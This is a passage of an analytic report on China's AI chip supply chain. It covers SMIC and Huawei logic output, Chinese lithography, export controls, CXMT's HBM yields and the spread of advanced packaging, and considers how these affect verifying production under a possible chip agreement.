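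Huawei's past sales don't establish what Chinese fabs can produce, because many of its accelerators contained dies made by TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and that it had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies. Even if every Ascend had two dies, those shipments would have used about 2.6 million, so the stockpile could have covered both years. SemiAnalysis expected it to run out around the middle of 2026. If it did, Huawei's output from now on will be a much better guide to what Chinese fabs can produce.

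Most of the production figures for 2026 are targets. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 units of the 950PR. The chip designer Cambricon aimed for 500,000 chips, depending on how much capacity SMIC would give it, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and considers HBM supply, not logic, the tightest limit.

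### Fifteen designers and one foundry

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes limited 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate problem for China's AI chip industry than design skill. This seems to conflict with SemiAnalysis's prediction that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for producing Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025, probably because Huawei gets priority. Huawei could have enough wafers but too little HBM, while smaller designers can't get enough wafers.

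SMIC's results also point to a shortage, although they cover all its nodes. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and raised prices. Its revenue rose to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until the middle or second half of 2028. He said computing chips might stay scarce after that.

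Because so many designers share so few fabs, it would be simpler under an agreement to count wafers at the foundries than to ask every designer what it had ordered. That advantage will shrink if the designers spread their orders across more foundries. Huawei reportedly plans to move some AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, and Biren has already started working with Huali.

Huawei is bringing out new accelerators faster. In September it said that the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and that it would release upgraded chips every year through 2029. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents this as a sign of growing strength. But a finished design doesn't guarantee large shipments, and a faster schedule increases demand for wafers while giving SMIC less time to raise yields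 on one die before the next arrives.

### Chinese lithography

To expand without foreign equipment, China first needs its own immersion scanners, since SMIC uses these today. In July 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that a Chinese immersion machine had gone into production for limited commercial use. Output is still small, at five lithography machines a year compared with 130 for ASML, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Five scanners would equip only a small part of one large 7 nm fab. Chinese companies are much stronger in etching and deposition tools, which helps because multiple patterning needs many of them.

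It isn't clear how well the Chinese scanners work. In November the Shanghai toolmaker SMEE said its machines had processed more than 10 million wafers on customers' production lines. But it was presenting a dry scanner, an older type that has no water film and can't print the critical layers of a 7 nm chip. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography expert at Hanyang University, told the Korea Herald that China had announced its own DUV machine several years ago but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

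Chinese EUV lithography is further off. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, senior Huawei executive Richard Yu publicly confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

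That same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production. ASML's first machines for volume production used light sources of about 250 watts. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long.

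Developers of Chinese EUV would have to solve several problems before it could support a fab. They need a far brighter light source that runs for months without contaminating the optics. They also need mirrors close to Zeiss's in quality, and Reuters' sources named optics as the main reason the prototype lags. The whole machine then has to print working chips, aligning each layer precisely, thousands of times a day. Finally, someone has to build it in quantity. The Shenzhen prototype contains parts salvaged from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, so the team can't simply order parts for another 15 machines to equip a large fab.

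ASML needed 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China should be faster because it knows that the approach works and has hired people who have done it before. Even so, Chinese fabs are very unlikely to make accelerators in volume with Chinese EUV machines before 2030. The experts Jo interviewed doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. Until it does, any growth in Chinese logic chip production will come from DUV machines, which SMIC could still use to improve its chips considerably.

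### Do export controls slow China or speed it up?

People who think US export controls work can point to Huawei's products. In 2020 TSMC made Huawei's Kirin 9000 phone processor on its 5 nm process. US rules then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and five years later SMIC made the Kirin 9030 on a less dense process. Three people familiar with China's EUV project, who have little reason to flatter US policy, told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

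But the export controls have also given Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* cites a warning from ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, that China would respond by developing lithography machines itself. China has since built an EUV prototype and started to produce immersion scanners. James describes Chinese AI demand as a captive market for SMIC, whose profit more than doubled in the third quarter. Those orders pay for new capacity and let SMIC learn from making more wafers, an opportunity most would-be rivals to TSMC lack.

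It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. China was spending heavily on chips before the US restrictions began, and its government has encouraged companies to buy Chinese accelerators even when the US allowed Nvidia to sell better ones. Looser controls might therefore not have reduced SMIC's orders by much, but they would certainly have let it buy better machines. The controls have clearly cut the number and quality of chips that China can make now, and have probably brought forward the date when it can do without foreign tools. The second effect could outweigh the first in the 2030s, but there is little sign that it will before 2030.

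The controls have also made China's chip production harder to track through declarations. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until 2020, and Biren also used TSMC. If they had stayed, many of China's AI chips would now come from the same few fabs in Taiwan as everyone else's, and TSMC would keep the records. Instead, production has moved to SMIC, then to Hua Hong and probably to Huawei, in plants that their owners have good reason to hide. The more precisely the US targets one named fab, the more China gains by spreading the work to others. Ahmad and Wagner argue similarly, in discussing SMIC's licensing, that sanctions on a single company lose force once other fabs know the process.

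The US government has nevertheless continued to target particular plants, as with the letters about Hua Hong in April 2026. That month, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act. The bill would restrict SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and China's leading memory makers by name, and would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt the same rules. There is no sign that the bill had become law by early December, or that the US had adopted another major control on chipmaking tools in the autumn.

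The debate in late 2026 was mostly about finished chips. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said agreement was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, after a controversy surrounding Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Such limits would do nothing to stop SMIC from expanding. They would send SMIC more orders by keeping Nvidia out of China, whereas the MATCH Act would make it harder for SMIC to get the machines to fill those orders.

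## High-bandwidth memory and CXMT

SMIC can supply Chinese designers with logic dies, but most of their accelerators also need HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and US rules have barred them from selling advanced HBM to China since December 2024. China's main hope of replacing them is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), its largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and servers.

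### Making a stack

HBM starts as DRAM dies. Before cutting the wafer, the maker etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data between layers. The maker then thins the wafer from the back to expose the vias, adds tiny solder bumps to both sides, tests the dies and cuts them apart. Next, machines stack 8 or 12 memory dies on a base die and align them to within a few micrometers (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). A final test shows whether the whole stack works.

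The vias take up space. SK Hynix fits 0.16 gigabits into each square millimeter of its HBM3 dies, compared with 0.296 for its ordinary DRAM, so a wafer of HBM holds far less memory even with perfect yield.

One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers succeeds 95% of the time, about 66% of stacks work (0.95⁸).

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
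| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

Tall stacks can have lower yields than this, because a slight tilt that is harmless in one layer adds up over twelve layers. Dies are also lost at the wafer stage. If 80% of dies pass their tests and 66% of stacks work, only 53% of all the dies made end up in a product.

A company can convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM by adding tools for the vias and bumps. The conversion doesn't need a new building, so satellite images of a DRAM fab wouldn't show whether it had started to make HBM.

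### The three leaders' plants

SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The effective number of producers is therefore about 2.6. All three are expanding because AI chip designers spend so much on memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four big US designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

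The three companies make HBM dies or stacks at about seven sites. SK Hynix uses Icheon and Cheongju in South Korea, and Samsung uses Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek and Cheonan. Micron uses Hiroshima in Japan and Taichung in Taiwan. The start dates below come from company statements or press reports available by early 2026, and some may have changed since.

| Company | New plant | Work | Planned start | What it adds |
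|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju | Dies | 2026 | Volume |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, South Korea | Dies | 2027 | A site |
| SK Hynix | West Lafayette, Indiana | Stacking | Second half of 2028 | A site in a new host state |
| Samsung | Cheonan expansion | Stacking | End of 2027 | Volume |
| Samsung | Fifth Pyeongtaek fab | Dies | 2028 | Volume |
| Micron | Singapore | Stacking | 2026–2027 | A site in a new host state |
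| Micron | Boise, Idaho | Dies | 2027 | A site in a new host state |
| Micron | New Hiroshima building | Dies | About 2028 | Volume |
| Micron | Clay, New York | Dies | About 2030 | A site |

If all of these plants open and make HBM, the three companies will have about twelve HBM sites by 2030. The fabs could also make ordinary DRAM, so the number making HBM may be lower. The United States and Singapore would join South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as host states. Any serious agreement would need the US even without these plants, so the expansion would add only Singapore to the governments required. An agreement that covered memory would already need Japan, which hosts HBM production, so TSMC's second Kumamoto fab would not add another government.

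### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT is already a large company. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) projects that CXMT's total DRAM capacity will reach about 350,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026, compared with 385,000 for Micron, 595,000 for SK Hynix and 720,000 for Samsung. CXMT has fabs in Hefei and Beijing and is adding a third site in Shanghai. But ordinary DRAM brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025.

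By the start of September 2026, CXMT had begun risk production of HBM3E, the generation that still brings in most HBM revenue. The Information first reported this, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* relayed that two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027.

In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, and one said that its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. CXMT had sent customers two versions, the second with changes to improve yield. By then, Samsung was selling HBM4, the next generation.

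The reported yield is plausible. Wang and colleagues assume that for eight-layer HBM3, an older and easier product, 35% of CXMT's dies pass and 70% of its stacks work, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. A 70% stack yield over eight layers means that each layer succeeds about 96% of the time. At the same rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work and the overall yield would be about 20%, the bottom of Reuters' range. In their model, CXMT loses more at the wafer stage than in stacking, although they call stacking its major obstacle.

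At a 25% yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers per working stack as a rival with a 70% yield. Ordinary DRAM is also currently more profitable for CXMT and gives more than three times as much memory per wafer. CXMT's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. If the company were guided only by profit, it would make very little HBM, so its output depends heavily on how hard the Chinese government pushes it to make more.

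Wang and colleagues allow for that pressure in their forecast:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) says CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers to HBM, twice the figure for the end of 2026. The lower number fits CXMT's filings better. Even SemiAnalysis, which published the forecast in the table, has been too optimistic before. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's capacity for making vias to match Micron's by the end of that year. CXMT may have installed the tools, but it was using very few wafers for HBM.

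On this forecast, CXMT would have about 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity in 2028. If its yield were still 25% and everyone else's were 70%, it would make a little under 5% of the world's working stacks. At a 50% yield, it would make about 9%. A list of HBM plants that left out CXMT could therefore cover less than 95% of world output by 2028.

Export controls affect some steps more than others. CXMT can't buy EUV machines, but its next DRAM node doesn't strictly need them, since Micron made a comparable one without EUV. According to Epoch AI, US controls cover the tools that fill the vias and some of the tools that etch them, but not most tools for cutting and bonding dies. CXMT also has a large stock of foreign tools. Lithography could become a tighter limit if Congress passes the MATCH Act, though Tom's Hardware reported an analysis projecting that Chinese scanners will remove that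 limit for DRAM after 2028. That seems optimistic given how few scanners China makes now.

CXMT's ownership structure would complicate a declaration. CXMT has about 31% of the economic interest in each of two companies that run its fabs, but controls 73% and 75% of their votes through agreements with other shareholders. To make CXMT declare those fabs, a rule would have to be based on control rather than majority ownership. CXMT also works with outside packaging companies such as Tongfu Microelectronics, which might have to declare any stacking they did.

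### Huawei's unnamed supplier

In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next accelerators would use its own HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. The two types are HiBL 1.0, for the Ascend 950PR, and HiZQ 2.0, for the more powerful 950DT. The 950PR was in mass production by early 2026. That September, Huawei had still not disclosed where or how the memory was made, according to a Reuters report relayed in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that Huawei was shipping HBM without a named source, even though no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

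There are several possible explanations:

- **A Huawei affiliate makes it.** Patel and colleagues name Wuhan Xinxin, or XMC, as the maker of Huawei's HBM wafers and SJSemi as the company that packages them. XMC left a public trace in March 2024, when it invited bids for an HBM line of 3,000 wafers per month, as the South China Morning Post reported. But in August 2025 its output was still on a research scale.
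- **CXMT makes it to Huawei's design.** Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to produce custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard.
- **Some of it isn't really HBM.** Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT makes in quantity. The 950PR has as much memory as the older 910C but half the bandwidth, and in a purported photo the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM.
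- **Some of it is foreign.** A teardown of the 910C found Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and Huawei could be using more of it in the 950DT.

Reports also name two smaller memory makers, Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure. Zuhair's *Huawei Plans In-House HBM Production For Next-Gen AI Products Targeted At China* cites a report by The Information that a Huawei-led group including Fujian Jinhua aimed to make HBM2, a much older type, in 2026. DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) reports that Huawei has joined SwaySure in a project to build a DRAM fab in Shenzhen, with a target of 140,000 wafers per month, starting at 28 nm. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) notes that Huawei denies running such fabs. The Shenzhen fab was still being planned or built in July 2026, so it can't have supplied a chip that was in production months earlier.

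CXMT probably makes LPDDR-type memory for the 950PR, while the 950DT probably uses HBM from CXMT and XMC along with some foreign stacks. Anyone who opened a 950PR could identify the type of memory and perhaps the company that made it, but not the plant. Huawei plans to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-connection density of Samsung's and SK Hynix's current chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but publishing the design wouldn't reveal which factory makes the memory.

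Huawei had therefore been making the 950PR for most of a year, and outside analysts still disagreed about who made one of its main components. An agreement that relied on public information to find undeclared plants could easily find them a year late.

The 950PR also weakens the case for using HBM to identify AI chips. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating answers. If Epoch AI is right about the chip's memory, a rule that covered only accelerators with standard HBM would miss the 950PR. A threshold for memory bandwidth would be harder to avoid than a rule based on the maker's name for the memory.

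### How long memory will limit Chinese AI chips

Epoch AI has estimated where the memory in Huawei's 2026 accelerators comes from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable memory source |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory other than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

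About a third of the chips with HBM use Chinese HBM, though the split is uncertain and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. By the end of 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks of 16 GB each, or 208 million GB. That is about nine times the 23 million GB in the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

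Prices suggest that the shortage is getting worse. TrendForce reports that the 950DT's indicated price rose by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Chinese buyers typically pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels.

In September 2025, Wccftech's *China’s AI Accelerator Industry Is ‘Nothing’ Without Access to Foreign HBM* suggested that China's HBM shortage could ease if the US didn't tighten its controls. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought the shortage could be more severe than China's slow progress alone would imply, because the three leading HBM makers were short of supply themselves and had less reason to risk breaking the controls. They expect DRAM in general to stay scarce until 2028 at the latest estimate.

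Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to start mattering less by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. Huawei's weaker processors will then limit its output more. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would equal about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s. This assumes that China makes 2 million DRAM wafers per month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Some analysts expect 1.4 million wafers per month, and even that is four times CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026, so the scenario is best read as an upper limit.

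Memory will probably remain the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production through 2027 and for much of 2028. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. That chip is due in 2027, so Huawei evidently doesn't expect Chinese suppliers to meet its needs by then.

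CXMT could change this fairly quickly if its yields improved. Going from 30,000 wafers per month at a 25% yield to 100,000 at 50% would raise its output of working stacks nearly sevenfold. Chinese designers could also get around the shortage sooner by putting slower memory in more of their chips, as Huawei seems to have done with the 950PR. They would then need more logic dies for the same amount of work, and SMIC's capacity could become the main limit again.

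## How advanced packaging is spreading

TSMC packaged almost all high-end accelerators until the end of 2025, but its lines are now so full that customers are turning to other packagers.

### How CoWoS and EMIB work

To make a CoWoS package, TSMC first builds an interposer on a silicon wafer, adding through-silicon vias, like those in HBM, and then layers of wiring. It then attaches tested processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer with thousands of tiny solder bumps. After filling the gaps with resin, TSMC cuts up the wafer and mounts each unit on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version called CoWoS-L, whose interposer is mostly organic material, with silicon only where neighboring dies need dense wiring.

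EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) connects dies with small silicon bridges instead of an interposer. Intel sets the bridges into the substrate, beneath the edges where two dies meet, and mounts the dies and HBM directly on top. This takes far less silicon, and wafer size doesn't limit package size, but the substrate is harder to make. A newer version, EMIB-T, also runs vertical connections through the bridges to improve the power supply.

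Neither method needs EUV, because older lithography machines can print the wiring, which is much coarser than in a leading-edge die. The other important tools are bonders, grinders, testers and wet-cleaning machines. The skill is mostly in managing heat. Silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts, so a large package bends as it cools, and a few bad joints can ruin it.

Larger packages bend more. Chipmakers measure package size in reticles, each about 8.6 cm², the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. By October 2026 TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, according to 张. Wei said he didn't think any other company could yet make five-reticle packages in volume.

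### Is packaging easier to enter than logic?

| | Advanced packaging | Leading-edge logic |
|---|---|---|
| Plant cost | $3.5 billion for Intel's New Mexico expansion; $7 billion planned for Amkor's two-phase Arizona campus | $20 billion or more for one large fab |
| Time to production | About 16 months to three years | Under two years in Tainan; four to five in Arizona |
| Tools | Several suppliers; seven to nine months or more for delivery | EUV machines from ASML only; customers already asking about 2029 and 2030 |
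| TSMC's yield | Above 98% | Within a general range of 50–85% for large dies |

Packaging capacity is cheaper to build than logic capacity. TSMC set aside 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6–13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items, and its CoWoS capacity will rise by about 60,000 wafers per month during the year. That suggests a cost of $100,000–210,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity, compared with about $500,000 in the example of a $20 billion logic fab. The estimate is rough, since the budget also covers items other than packaging and spending in 2025 paid for some of the new capacity.

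A packager can also save time by reusing a building. In August 2024, TSMC bought the display factory that became its AP8 campus, and it aimed to start small-scale production there by the end of 2025. TSMC's new campus in Chiayi is taking about two years from the start of construction to first production. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to begin production in early 2028.

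Packaging tools are scarce, but no single company controls the supply. In July 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) described equipment makers waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders and worrying about a price war. That worry makes sense only if TSMC can choose between suppliers, which it can't do for EUV machines. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that substrates and packaging materials are also scarce, so a newcomer would still have to wait.

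The main barrier to the spread of advanced packaging is yield. TSMC's CoWoS yield is above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Going by Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the four big US designers spent about $4.60 on logic and memory for every $1 they spent on packaging, and a failed package wastes the chips as well as the packaging.

Cost per working accelerator = (dies and memory + packaging) / packaging yield

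At TSMC this comes to $5.60 / 0.98, or about $5.71. A rival with a 90% yield would have to charge 46% less than TSMC to match that. Below a yield of about 80%, it couldn't match TSMC even if it charged nothing. Huawei, which can't use TSMC, reportedly accepted a yield of about 75% on its Ascend 910C.

These figures matter less while TSMC is at full capacity, and TSMC has little reason to keep rivals out of packaging. Wei told analysts in July that he welcomed EMIB-T because a customer who finds packaging elsewhere can buy more TSMC wafers. He called wafers and packaging "two different things". Packaging brought in only a little over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. But Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving logic business to others.

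### TSMC's capacity and sites

| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Just over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 |
| End of 2026 | About 130,000 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

The figures up to 2027 come from equipment makers and were reported in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which adds that optimists expect 240,000–260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028. Other estimates for 2026 are close. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000, and TrendForce relayed a range of 120,000–140,000.

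Forecasts have tended to be too low. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES expected 88,000 for the end of 2026, and the likely figure is now almost 50% higher. If an agreement based its inspection budgets or reporting limits on such a forecast, they would soon have to be revised.

It isn't clear how long the shortage will last. In June, TrendForce reported investors' estimates that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from around 20% to about 10% by the end of the year. But TSMC has considered raising CoWoS prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. This suggests that TSMC doesn't expect to have idle lines soon.

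Most of the known expansion in Taiwan is at two of TSMC's seven packaging campuses. AP8 in Tainan has floor space for 40,000–50,000 CoWoS wafers per month, about a third of TSMC's current total, but SemiWiki reported that TSMC was expected to use some of it for other kinds of packaging. At AP7 in Chiayi, the second phase was due to start production in 2026, before the first in 2027, because builders had found archaeological remains on the first plot, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025). TSMC has also added buildings at Zhunan and Taichung.

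A facility's name may not show whether it would need to be declared as a production site. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to establish advanced packaging hub in Kaohsiung industrial park* (2026) describes a place for testing materials and equipment, which probably would not. AP8 might need to be declared for only some of its floors.

### Arizona wafers still go to Taiwan

*NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that TSMC's Arizona fab made some of its first dies for Nvidia's GB300 accelerator in July 2026, but that they still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona. Also in July, Taiwan's government approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary for a wafer fab and a packaging plant, according to *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026). TSMC again promised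 on-site packaging when it broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab in December, but Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) gives no opening date. If construction takes as long as in Chiayi, production is unlikely before late 2028.

Amkor may succeed before Rapidus does, because it has the assured orders that Rapidus lacks. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC, the market leader, to expand packaging and testing in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). TSMC will buy these services from Amkor (Evertiq, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026). Nvidia, the largest likely user of the extra US capacity, has paid Amkor in advance to support it (Hsiao, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*, 2026).

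Until about 2028, inspectors in Taiwan could count most of the accelerator dies that TSMC makes in Arizona. After that, a growing number of accelerators could go from wafer to finished package without leaving the US.

### Whole packages and single steps

Many companies in AI chip packaging do only part of the job. UMC, for example, can make interposers, and AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the big cloud companies are looking to both UMC and Amkor for capacity. A plant that makes only interposers never handles a processor or an HBM stack. Other plants receive processors and HBM stacks that TSMC has already joined, and mount them on substrates or test them.

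| Company | Main locations | Work on AI chips | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan; Arizona planned | Whole job | Dominant |
| ASE and its subsidiary SPIL | Taiwan | Substrate mounting and testing for TSMC; some whole packages | Expanding |
| Amkor | South Korea; Arizona under construction | Whole packages and single steps | Expanding |
| Intel | New Mexico; Malaysia | Whole job, with EMIB | One announced outside customer for its own chips |
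| Samsung | South Korea | Whole job, with its I-Cube method | Small orders |
| Rapidus | Chitose, Japan | Whole job planned | Development |
| SJSemi, Tongfu, JCET | China | Varies by company; public details are scarce | Serving Chinese designers |

**ASE** is the world's largest packaging company and has the most experience working with TSMC. It is racing to expand now that Amkor has the Arizona agreement, according to *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (Wang, 2026). ASE already does the later steps for TSMC, so to make whole packages it mainly needs to add the step that joins dies and memory. An inspector might see little sign of this change from outside.

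**Intel's** EMIB is the only packaging method that competes with CoWoS at scale and doesn't depend on TSMC. In November 2026 Microsoft became the first company to announce that it would use EMIB for its own Azure chips. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) notes that neither company named the chip or gave a production date. Microsoft designs server processors as well as AI accelerators, so the deal doesn't prove that Intel will package frontier chips for it. If Intel does, Malaysia could become a host state that an agreement covering only logic and memory would leave out.

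Samsung packages accelerators for a few small chip designers, mostly near its HBM plants, so a list of sites that already covered memory might not need any new ones for Samsung. Rapidus is adding packaging around its Chitose fab, according to *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (Wang, 2026), but it has no AI chips to package yet.

Packaging is probably the easiest of the three main steps for China to expand, because export controls restrict its tools the least. Chinese packagers' main difficulties are getting enough HBM and raising yields.

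An agreement could avoid listing dozens of minor plants by defining a packaging site as any place where a processor die and HBM are first joined in one unit. With CoWoS this happens on the interposer, and with EMIB on the substrate, so a rule that covered only interposers would miss EMIB.

### Panels instead of wafers

TSMC is developing a packaging method called CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), which replaces the round wafer with a square panel. A 310 by 310 mm panel has only 36% more area than a 300 mm wafer, but it can hold nine 100 by 100 mm packages instead of four because large square packages fit better on a square panel. These counts match an industry estimate, relayed by TrendForce, of nine to twelve packages per panel, up from four per wafer.

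TrendForce also relays a plan for a pilot line at VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary, and large-scale production at AP7 in Chiayi from the end of 2028. In July, Wei said TSMC's cheaper alternative to CoWoS needed about another year to mature enough for production, which would fit early output in 2027 or 2028. Most of the volume should therefore come from Chiayi, where TSMC already has a campus. But VisEra would be a new declarant if each operating company had to report its own plants.

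Panels would also make wafers per month a poor measure of packaging capacity. A plant could replace 1,000 wafers with 1,000 panels and more than double its output of large packages. Even without panels, a wafer that yields a dozen of today's packages might yield only four of the larger ones TSMC is developing. Declarations should therefore count finished packages and the dies and HBM stacks in each.

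In the longer term, panel packaging could bring in new companies. Display makers already handle large rectangular panels and own suitable cleanrooms. Taiwan's Innolux, which sold TSMC the AP8 building, already does simpler panel packaging. But accelerators need much finer wiring, so display makers are unlikely to package them in volume before 2030.

TSMC also stacks logic dies on top of one another with a method called SoIC. This adds a step before CoWoS and usually doesn't replace it, because the stack still has to sit beside HBM. If memory makers eventually put HBM on top of the processor, the work of joining the two could move to a memory plant.

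### Packaging will probably spread before logic

Memory is already the least concentrated of the three steps, with an effective number of producers of about 2.6, while packaging was still close to 1 at the end of 2025. TrendForce puts 2026 packaging capacity at 120,000–140,000 wafers per month at TSMC and 50,000–60,000 at outside packagers. If all of it made whole accelerator packages and two companies split the outside capacity equally, the effective number would be 1.7–2.0. The true figure must be lower, perhaps 1.1–1.5, because some outside lines do only a single packaging step and new lines take time to fill.

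A reasonable estimate for packaging outside China is 1.5–2 by 2028. Logic was between 1.1 and 1.4 on the latest figures, and neither Samsung nor Intel is likely to make large numbers of frontier accelerator dies before 2028. Packaging should therefore become less concentrated a year or two before logic does, though it will probably stay more concentrated than memory.

A fall in AI spending could delay the spread of advanced packaging, since TSMC's overflow orders would be the first to disappear. Amkor's Arizona plant would be safer than most because of its long contract and because customers want packaging in the US.

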